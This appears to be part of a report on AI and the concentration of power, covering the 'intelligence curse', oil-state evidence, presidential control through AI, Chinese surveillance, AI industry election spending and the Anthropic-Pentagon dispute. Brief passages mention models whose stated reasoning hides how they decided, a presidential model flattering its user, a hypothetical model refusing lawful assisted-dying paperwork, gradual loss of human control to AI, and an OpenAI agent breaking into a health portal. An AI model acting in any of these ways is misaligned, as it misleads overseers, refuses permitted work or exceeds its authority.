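In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a related argument in which powerful people play a larger part. They say that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten a ruler's hold on power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, would remove the first reason. States and companies would earn more by investing in AI than in people, so they would gradually stop investing in people. Drago and Laine call this incentive the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that afflicts many countries rich in oil or minerals.

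A common reply is that some jobs will survive because customers want a human. Most parents, for instance, would rather leave their children with a human teacher. Drago and Laine accept this but ask who would pay for the school. A government funds schools partly because educated adults later pay more tax, and that return disappears if the adults have no work. A government could still tax AI companies and spend the money on its people, but it might then fall behind a rival state that spent everything on more AI.

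They expect the curse to be stronger than the one linked to oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have a long-term reason to develop other industries, and extracting it takes workers. AI keeps improving, and with capable robots it could eventually produce and maintain more AI.

The two accounts differ over who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine mainly picture human owners and officials who no longer need anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues also consider the possibility that owners hand decisions to AI because it makes them faster and better, until no human is effectively in control. Limits on wealth or office might restrain a small group of owners, but would do little if the owners had lost control too.

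Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues explain why citizens might be unable to recover lost bargaining power. They use the sociologist Michael Mann's division of social power into economic, ideological, military and political sources. In the past, people who lost power from one source could often use another to resist. When the rich captured political institutions, mass movements and the threat of unrest could force a compromise, and when states built up their armies and police, they still needed people to work. AI could weaken citizens' power from all four sources at once by reducing the value of labour, letting a few similar models shape opinion, replacing soldiers with machines, and giving the state cheap surveillance that helps it suppress dissent.

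This step is the most important in the argument and one of the least certain, because it requires the four declines to overlap. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe autonomous weapons as still largely under development, but trace the displacement of workers by automation back to the 1980s. If armies still need soldiers for decades after employers stop needing office workers, citizens would have some time to use their remaining leverage to protect their other sources of bargaining power.

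### What oil states show

Governments funded by oil are the closest thing to a real test of whether citizens lose bargaining power when their work is no longer needed. Political scientists call them rentier states because they rely on rents, in this case income from owning a resource, instead of taxing what their people produce.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He rated each government from 0 to 10 for democracy and checked whether its dependence on oil exports predicted its rating five years later. He allowed for income, the earlier rating, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A state as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products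 did not. This fits the argument about labour well, because farming employs many people and brings the state little easy revenue.

Looking for the reason, Ross found that states that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales were more democratic. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, so the lost bargain over taxes seems to explain only part of the pattern. Spending to buy off discontent and higher military budgets may explain some of the rest. Because Ross counted taxes on company profits together with taxes on people, his result can't show whether a government funded by taxes on AI companies would behave more like Kuwait or more like Denmark.

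Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the whole finding. Oil-rich countries differ from others in lasting ways, such as their history and culture, so comparing countries can make the effects of those differences look like effects of oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to block democracy. There was already a hint of this problem in a footnote to Ross's article. When he controlled for each country's permanent features, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

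Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. There was no strong sign of a curse before the 1970s, but foreign companies kept most of the oil profits then. Governments later nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and began to collect the money themselves. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and the result held when Andersen and Ross controlled for each country's permanent features. Their explanation for the timing is convincing, because the theory concerns what governments do with oil money, and most governments had not been receiving it before the 1970s.

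If the same holds for AI, a lot depends on who collects the profits. A government that taxes or owns the leading AI companies could come to resemble an oil state after 1980. A government whose citizens buy AI services from foreign companies would lose the taxes on their wages without gaining AI profits to replace them. It would probably be poor and dependent on those companies, rather than rich and free to ignore its people.

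The oil studies also provide better evidence about dictatorships than about democracies. In a later review, Ross (2015) found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, but this does not show that new wealth would destroy a working democracy. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested the effect on democracy more directly by comparing each of 12 countries with similar countries that had no oil shock. In most cases oil harmed democracy in the long run, but not in countries that had been highly democratic beforehand.

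Norway is the best-known example. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a watchful press. Drago and Laine put its national investment fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. They take Norway as proof that good institutions can overcome the curse, but warn that few states have them and that building them takes a long time.

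Norway, however, shows only that a democracy can handle a large new source of income while it still needs its people. Oil brings in about 30% of the state's revenue, so most of the money still comes from elsewhere, and Norwegians still staff the hospitals, the ministries and the army. No oil state has been in the situation AI could create, in which the state needs hardly any of its people.

A democracy can survive oil wealth even without strong institutions inherited from the past. Timor-Leste, one of the most oil-dependent countries in the world, became a stable democracy without them. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll study Guyana, which recently made a huge oil discovery, and conclude that reforming the rules of political competition can protect a democracy even where politicians still have access to the oil money. Countries that expect large revenues from AI could start such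 reforms now, while politicians still depend on voters' work.

Rulers sometimes share oil money without sharing power. Drago and Laine compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar oil income per person and long-serving autocrats. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. The research they cite attributes generosity like Oman's to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a ruler with advanced AI, who could foresee and stop a revolt. Even where such threats work, citizens get clinics and schools but no way to remove the ruler.

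### Signs in jobs, wages and taxes

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, compared with 75% from oil in Saudi Arabia. To match even Norway's dependence on oil, the corporate share would have to grow to more than two and a half times its 2022 level. A large rise that came mainly from companies with few employees would be a strong sign that citizens were losing bargaining power, because it would directly measure how much the state depends on such companies for revenue. But the rise would probably come only after many of the jobs had gone.

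Employment figures could change sooner, but they are harder to interpret. Drago and Laine expect companies to start by hiring fewer junior staff, which causes less trouble than firing people, and to lay off people in more senior roles later, often during a recession. Total employment could therefore look healthy at first. A drop in junior hiring in 2026 would fit this prediction, but employers also cut it when business slows or borrowing becomes expensive. So by itself, the drop would be weak evidence that AI was replacing workers, and even weaker evidence that citizens were losing political influence.

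Labour's share of national income is a more relevant measure, but many things besides AI affect it, including trade, the strength of unions and the market power of large firms. Standard statistics also count income from AI as ordinary income from capital. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring it separately, along with the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. Investment in AI has added to recent growth in the United States. Spending on data centres mostly reflects what investors expect AI to do later, though some people read the growth as an early sign of an economy without workers.

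Wages could even be misleading evidence. In a simulation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which both papers use, wages rise while machines take over some tasks, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. If this is right, good wages in 2026 neither refute nor support the argument. Because the theory fits both rising and falling wages, it is difficult to test before it is too late. For now, the case that citizens will lose leverage depends mainly on economic models and the history of oil states.

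### Votes, warnings and shared ownership

The simplest objection is that people don't need a job to vote. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies hesitate to cut pensions because pensioners turn out at elections. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while ministers relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even how to interpret existing law. Governments would also lose less by weakening the vote if the people affected contributed little. The example of pensioners is only partly reassuring because they live in states that still need everyone else's work. But it does show that votes give people influence that doesn't depend on their work, and the strike example would end differently if the ruler faced an election the following spring.

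People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Societies adapted to the printing press and the internet, and some scholars expect them to adapt to AI through new habits and market pressure, without much planning. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues answer that societies may have years rather than decades to adapt, and that the same changes may weaken the unions, parties and agencies that would have to respond. A booming economy could also hide the loss of bargaining power. These are good reasons to expect a slow response, but they don't rule one out. In the early years, most people would still have jobs, votes and money, and many would have reason to defend them. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that gradual scenarios also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Even if progress never paused, voters and unions could delay automation or attach conditions to it.

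The most promising remedy is to give everyone a share in AI systems. Drago and Laine want AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them and, later on, systems that individuals control and that serve their interests. They compare AI to bronze and iron weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite ruled the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm many ordinary men, and power spread more widely. AI that runs cheaply on many people's own machines might also spread power, while AI that needs enormous data centres would favour whoever owns them.

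Owning shares in the companies that do the work is safer for citizens than a monthly payment from the state, because a government can cut a payment in a single budget. Shares could also give citizens votes in those companies. But shares have value only while courts enforce the owners' rights, and Kulveit and colleagues note that states have seized property before. People who own a little of everything may also have no practical say in how any of it is run, much as small investors have little influence over large companies today. Spreading ownership would help most if it happened early, while the state still needs citizens' work and they can insist on legal protections for what they own.

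## Executive control through automated government

A coup needs people willing to break the law, but an elected leader could gain much of the same control more or less lawfully by letting AI make decisions that civil servants now make. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes how this might happen in the United States. The title refers to unitary executive theory, which holds that the president alone has executive power and so must control everyone who exercises it. The Supreme Court has moved towards this theory, mostly in cases about whether presidents can dismiss officials. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, thinks the law was never the main obstacle to presidential control. The executive branch has nearly 3 million employees, and no president can know what they are all doing. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, who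 was used to the army, would give orders as president and find that nothing happened.

### The limits that AI could remove

Rozenshtein estimates that even a diligent president can follow only 20 or 30 major issues. Officials decide the rest. They can delay an order or interpret it narrowly, and they may not know what the president wants. Rozenshtein imagines training a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then having all agencies check their work against the model. An official drafting a rule on wetland permits would learn that the draft conflicts with the president's energy policy, even if the president has never thought about wetlands. Aides would occasionally show the president a sample of the model's answers to keep it accurate.

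A model's prediction of what the president wants can be wrong. If it is wrong about organic food labels, for example, the president may never find out, and whoever chooses the model's training data gains some of the president's authority.

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, expects the larger change to come from information moving up to the president. He describes a model in the Oval Office that draws on data from across the government and advises the president directly. This would also strengthen executive control, since a president who can see what an agency is doing is better able to correct it. The model could also flatter the president, which would be dangerous in a crisis.

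As in a coup, AI would also replace people who might leak an illegal order, or refuse it for fear that a later government would prosecute them. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, which Rozenshtein co-wrote, points out that the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq came to light because people inside the government spoke up. An AI system built to protect government secrets would not report such abuses unless someone designed it to.

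The law is also milder in practice because agencies lack the staff to catch every violation. If the fine for a minor violation is $1,000 and inspectors catch one violation in fifty, the average fine per violation is $20. If software catches all of them, the average rises to $1,000, although Congress has not changed the law. Rozenshtein argues that legislators set many penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor cases. A president could defend full enforcement by citing the constitutional duty to "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed.

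The table sets out the five limits in Rozenshtein's argument, with legal constraints that he and DiNapoli identify.

| Human limit | How AI could weaken it | Law that would still apply |
|---|---|---|
| A president can follow only a few dozen issues. | A model of the president's views checks decisions in every agency. | Congress can attach conditions to funding, and the president cannot delegate some duties, such as deciding whether to approve a bill. |
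| Agencies cannot pursue every violation. | Software detects violations and starts enforcement automatically. | The Fourth Amendment restricts searches. Due process and equal protection apply, but accurate and consistent software might satisfy both. |
| Government messages take staff and time. | AI writes a different message for each citizen at almost no cost. | Very little, because the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech. |
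| Emergencies are rare and end. | Constant AI-assisted attacks give presidents a reason to keep emergency powers. | Courts have sometimes ruled against presidents in emergencies, but they usually defer. |
| Security operations leave time for oversight. | Secret systems act within seconds, in ways that even officials cannot explain. | Congress controls war powers and spending, but may hear of an operation only afterwards. |

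The Presidential Records Act would probably also cover some of a president's exchanges with a model. But DiNapoli notes that most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. Federal employees have little legal privacy in their work messages, so a president could use AI to read them.

### One denied claim

Imagine a warehouse worker with a back injury who applies for a disability benefit. An AI system reads her medical file and rejects the claim. The letter says she can sit for six hours a day and could therefore do office work.

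She gets a doctor to confirm that she can't sit for more than an hour, and appeals. But if the system rejected her mainly because of a four-month gap in her treatment, when she had no insurance, her new evidence doesn't address the main reason for the rejection. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite growing evidence that the reasoning a model displays may not match how it reached its answer. Officials can hide their real reasons too, but a lawyer can question them under oath and compare their answers with what colleagues remember.

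Errors are harder to find when a system makes many decisions. If an agency's AI system decides 2 million claims a year and wrongly rejects 3% of all applicants, 60,000 people lose money they should have received. Fifty reviewers each examining 1,000 random files would cover 2.5% of the decisions and come across about 1,500 of the errors. Reviewing only appeals would catch more errors per file, but would miss everyone who believed the rejection letter and didn't appeal. The agency could use a second AI system to check the first, but someone would have to check that system too.

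Suppose a woman appeals a decision that a government agency made using an AI model. Her lawyer asks which model the agency used, what instructions it was given and which facts the decision was based on. The agency has kept only the decision letter, and the supplier says the rest is a trade secret. The judge has nothing to contradict the letter's plausible explanation, so the appeal fails.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that institutions might cope with any one of these problems, but not with all three together. With full records, an expert could have rerun the claim without the treatment gap and shown that the result changed. A judge might also have sent the case back because the agency could not justify its decision, but only after realising that the letter was not a real justification. The worker's story is invented, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues discuss benefit denial as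 a possibility without documenting a case.

A leader who wanted to cut benefits could quietly make the eligibility software stricter, avoiding the debate in the legislature that a public change to the rules would provoke. The stricter software would produce thousands of rejections, and each would look like a judgement about one person.

### Surveillance and protest in China

Watching a whole population used to take an enormous staff. Page (2026) notes in *AI and democracy: friend or foe?* that near the end of the regime, the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants, or roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. AI could do much of that work for far less money.

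*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure the political effect. The researchers searched almost 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from facial-recognition companies, and used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest.

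This made it hard to tell whether the technology worked, since the places that bought most of it also had the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but which the police can't control. They identified the weather conditions that made unrest more likely and found that these had less effect where the police had already bought more AI. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely places differ) in past purchases cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. Buying AI together with surveillance cameras cut it by about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that the result did not simply reflect better-run local governments.

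The result is good evidence but not conclusive. Although the weather was random, the purchases were not, so cities that bought AI may have changed their policing in other ways as well. In the simplest version of the analysis, the main estimate was only marginally significant. Beraja and colleagues also do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. They did find that police forces that bought AI hired fewer people a year later, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This bears directly on Rozenshtein's argument, because the technology seems to have reduced the number of officers on whom the authorities depended.

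Later research supports the distinction between cameras and the software that identifies people. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used 8.2 million street images to locate cameras and compared them with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone had no reliable city-wide effect, although in the most heavily watched places they discouraged protest within about 200 metres and may have moved some of it slightly further away. The paper's proposed explanation is that facial recognition lets police find organisers before a protest grows. The city-wide result is an association and does not prove that the software caused the lower number of protests.

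People may also get used to being watched. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that surveillance makes Chinese citizens follow everyday rules more closely at first, but that the effect weakens as they learn how risky disobedience really is.

Protest has not disappeared. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, cite rising protest counts and the 2022 demonstrations against COVID lockdowns. However, the newest count, in Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026), is 846 protests from April to June 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier. Freedom House attributes much of the fall to a censorship campaign that began in February, and estimates that protest posts on the video platform Douyin dropped by half. Neither trend shows whether surveillance reduces protest,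 because nobody knows how many protests there would have been without it.

Beraja and colleagues found that winning a police contract after unrest tripled a firm's likelihood of starting to export, which may be the most worrying finding for democracies. Carrozza and colleagues think these exports may help governments that are becoming authoritarian more than those that already are. China spent decades building a network of local informants and officials, but an elected government with authoritarian ambitions can now buy parts of a surveillance system ready-made. It would still face courts and newspapers that Chinese police don't, so the Chinese estimates probably overstate what the same software would achieve in a working democracy.

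### Government uses in 2025 and 2026

The clearest American example of AI used to manage staff comes from early 2025, when the Trump administration emailed federal employees about returning to the office, staff cuts and an offer of deferred resignation. Rozenshtein reports that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies, and later used AI to judge whether employees' weekly accounts of their work described essential tasks. He infers that the same method could detect disloyalty, but his account doesn't establish that DOGE used it that way or that anyone lost a job because of a model's answer.

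In immigration enforcement, the main dispute concerns ELITE, a tool Palantir built for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) sets out the conflicting accounts. According to internal ICE documents obtained by the news site 404 Media, ELITE maps possible deportation targets, provides files on individuals and scores how likely an address is to be current. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, says the tool produces standardised address data and is not meant to be a principal basis for legally significant decisions. That description keeps ELITE out of the "high impact" category, which carries stricter rules. But later reporting and sworn testimony from officers indicate that ICE also uses it to find "target rich" areas.

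There is therefore good evidence that ELITE helps ICE decide where to look. How accurate it is, who checks its results and how much it influences arrests remain unknown. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment, and that some new employees could use the app before passing background checks. People who want to challenge ELITE already face the same secrecy that defeated the imaginary benefit claimant.

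*ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program* (Schwenk, 2025) reports that ICE has also bought software to monitor speech from Zignal Labs, whose customers include the Pentagon and the Israeli military. The purchase alone does not show whose posts ICE reads or whether it has acted against anyone for criticising the government. An agency might not need a specialist supplier. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that ordinary language models can classify messages and map social connections, two tasks that state surveillance systems already perform.

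These cases concern particular tasks and fall well short of a president controlling the whole government through AI. Lawfare acknowledges that the most advanced systems have not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

### The case for automated decisions

Two caseworkers can read the same file and reach opposite decisions because one is tired or dislikes the applicant. Software can apply the same standard to everyone, and it is easier to test than a caseworker because an auditor can run 10,000 old claims through it again, changing only the applicants' postcodes, and see which decisions differ.

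A large number of decisions can even help reviewers. The fifty reviewers in the earlier example would miss most individual errors, but by checking 50,000 randomly chosen files they could estimate the overall error rate to within about 0.15 percentage points. If they found that the rate had doubled after a software update, a court or legislature could order the agency to reopen every affected claim. This works only if the reviewers have the complete files and can recognise a wrong decision.

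Another argument for presidential control is that voters elect the president, so officials who ignore the president's wishes are ignoring the voters. Rozenshtein considers this a poor argument, but it has some force where the law leaves a choice of policy to the president. It doesn't justify following illegal orders, and it is weak on minor questions. For example, a model might infer the president's view on wetland permits from old speeches, but few people would have chosen the president for that view.

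Citizens can use AI to watch the government too. Page gives the example of Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to find suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 people, in which using AI to research political questions improved participants' knowledge about as much as an ordinary internet search did. Rosie is the more encouraging example because most citizens don't have time to check thousands of receipts. But a program like Rosie can't check records that an agency withholds.

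### Logs, human sign-off and equal access

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want public bodies to keep a record of every AI decision, including the information used, the model's version, its instructions and its uncertainty. Courts and auditors could then search across cases and test how the result changes when one fact changes. This is the most useful of the proposed safeguards because it does not require anyone to trust the model's own explanation. Someone outside the agency would need access to the records, and a government could still classify the records of military and intelligence systems. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could refuse to fund a president's personal model unless it stores its prompts, answers and logs.

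Human sign-off is often a weaker safeguard than it sounds. An official who must review 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. Sign-off works better when officials have time to read the file, can reject the recommendation without being punished, and must answer for the decision. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would therefore match the safeguards to the use. A court could let AI draft internal research notes with few restrictions, but a system that recommended bail or prison sentences would require disclosure to the people affected, human approval and a right of appeal.

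Lawfare suggests giving courts and legislatures better AI so they can keep up with the executive. Government systems might also automatically send reports to congressional committees or comply with court orders. Better tools would help a judge who must understand a complicated system in a few days. They would help Congress less, because members often put their party ahead of the institution, and the president's supporters may not want to investigate. The president can also veto new restrictions.

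Independent inspectors inside the government could fill part of this gap. Rozenshtein proposes one with technical staff and access to secret systems. But Lawfare lists mass firings of inspectors general among the recent strains on American government. An inspector the president can dismiss offers much less protection than a court that can demand the records itself.

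## Influence of AI companies over lawmakers and public agencies

A president who automated the executive branch would need a company to supply the AI, and that company would gain some power. A company can influence government even if it could never seize a state, which is the danger Cotra considers. It can pay for election campaigns and lobbyists, sell an agency a system that the agency later can't do without, or write its own values into the model's specification so that they affect the agency's work. Election spending appears in public filings, but an agency may not notice its dependence until it falls out with the supplier, and it may never notice that the company's values are affecting its work.

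### Election money in 2026

US law lets a super PAC, a type of political committee, raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it acts independently of candidates. Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter limits on political money, reports in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the November midterm elections. Dark money groups don't disclose their donors.

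AI super PACs spent much less than that on the races, with $79 million going to 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses another tracker of federal filings and puts the total at $72.3 million. Of that, $27.9 million came from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want more safeguards or oppose the industry's influence.

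| Network | Main donors | Aim | General election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Light regulation, with one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for the leading developers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
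| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make AI money a liability for candidates | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

Anthropic also gave $40 million to a nonprofit allied with Public First. The company barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so Bores's defeat did not gain the industry an ally.

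After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's analysis of the filings. The largest sum in these races was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On election day, voters also went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

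Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that this makes the effect of the money on these defeats hard to separate from that of a bad year for Republicans. Success rates can also mislead. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that AI donors have imitated, could advertise a success rate of about 92% largely by backing favourites. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

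Political money can also influence lawmakers without deciding a race. A legislator who has seen $8 million of advertising spent against a colleague may quietly drop a bill, and no filing will record it. White thinks much of the crypto industry's leverage came from this kind of fear, and that the 2026 losses have reduced it. AI donors probably face the same problem, at least on subjects voters care about, because Andrews used her opponent's backing as an insult.

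Money spent in favour of regulation also deserves scrutiny. Leading the Future's backers argue that regulation entrenches established companies, and a rich developer can afford compliance staff that a start-up can't. Public First's proposals may be good, but wealthy donors with a stake in the outcome are paying to promote them.

### Lobbying

Lobbying costs less than campaign spending and attracts less attention. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). This was 61% more than a year earlier, but less than Leading the Future spent against Bores alone. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

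Election filings show that some of the money supports AI regulation, and POGO, a government watchdog, notes that some companies favour more oversight. The filings contradict the head of an AI safety nonprofit, whom POGO quotes as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Lobbying totals don't record which side of a bill a company took, so they can't show how much was spent on blocking rules.

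In 2025 technology groups lobbied for a moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate rejected it. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court and told the Commerce Department to consider withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" rules. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, recounts both events. The order gave the industry part of what the Senate had refused. This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the order, since an administration that dislikes regulation might have issued it anyway.

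### Dependence on a supplier

A tax office might start using one company's model to answer letters. Three years later, the staff who used to answer them might have left, and the company could triple its price. If the office refused to pay, nobody would answer the letters. Officials can foresee this, so the company can influence them without making threats.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare this kind of dependence with SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, and with GPS, which the US government controls. Whoever runs such a system can pressure its users by threatening to shut them out. A government that uses AI can face this pressure at several points. It needs advanced chips, which come from a narrow supply chain and are subject to export controls. It also needs the developer's permission to use the model and usually a cloud provider to run it. A problem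 at any one of these points can interrupt the service. Most countries can't train a leading model of their own to avoid this dependence.

### Rules that come with the model

In normative centralization, a government that buys an AI model also gets the developer's rules, built into the model as values. Some authority then passes from elected officials to the people who write model specifications. This influence is harder to notice than a cutoff of chips or cloud services, which a government would recognize as pressure.

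Suppose a country's parliament has legalised assisted dying after years of debate, and the health ministry buys a foreign model to help doctors with paperwork. A doctor asks which forms a patient must sign. The developer's rules require the model to treat any question about ending a life as a sign of danger, so it recommends a crisis line and doesn't mention the forms. The developer never considered this country's law, and the ministry didn't choose the rule.

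The ministry could probably fix this with a few lines of instructions or further training. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that buyers can often customise a model, and that developers revise their specifications under political and commercial pressure. They expect defaults to matter most where an agency lacks the skill or authority to change them. A refusal like the one in this example would at least prompt a doctor to complain. Officials might never find out if the model described one policy option more warmly than another in thousands of briefing notes.

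This is the least documented of the three routes to influence. The mechanism is plausible and the specifications exist, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues don't show that a developer's defaults changed a government's decision.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known conflict over a developer's rules was about limits in a contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept a similar term. Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain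 risk, and the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

Anthropic challenged the decision in court. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a case about a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority held that the department had ample support for its view that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk.

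Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises the petition, in which Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with a California federal court's ruling on a parallel designation. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

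The dispute can be read as a case of company overreach, in which a private supplier wrongly tried to decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a weapon, but neither can vote out Anthropic's chief executive. Eastman (2026) takes this position in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, writing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Commanders also have reason to worry that a supplier might later change the software they use.

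It can equally be read as a check on the state. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would let a leader do without soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. "Any lawful use" offers little protection where the law does not yet address the technology, or where the executive's own lawyers decide what is lawful. Rozenshtein, who describes this danger in his account of presidential control through AI, was among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic, along with 149 former judges, retired senior officers and employees of OpenAI and Google.

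Refusing to sell is different from controlling what the buyer does, and this distinction weakens much of the overreach argument. Anthropic stated its limits openly in a contract, which is less troubling than a hidden default because the Pentagon knew what it was getting and could buy from another company. The government went further than buying elsewhere, since the exclusion also covers contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports lawyers' advice that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The government's response could discourage other suppliers from setting limits.

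A contract clause is a weak safeguard against abuse of power. Anthropic had already relaxed some of its terms, a new chief executive could relax the rest, and a competitor with fewer scruples could take over the work. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues observe that, whichever side one prefers, important decisions about values in such cases happen outside democratic processes. If Congress wrote limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law, they would bind every supplier and every administration, and nobody could say that a company had imposed them.

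### The White House accord

Four days after the appeals ruling, about 20 technology executives and investors had lunch at the White House and signed a "morally binding" accord with the president. It encourages companies to adopt internal controls during training, set up a team to prevent unintended intrusions by AI systems, and hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that committee would be each company's own board.

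Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, calls this self-regulation turned into state policy. No public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company for breaking its promises. Görgen also doubts that the companies will report honestly, because OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into an Australian health portal but didn't tell the government until 10 September, and then left the incident off a public list.

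Defenders see the accord as a first step. Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, wants Congress to turn it into law. This would answer Görgen's main objection, but only if the law also sent the audits to a public body and set penalties.

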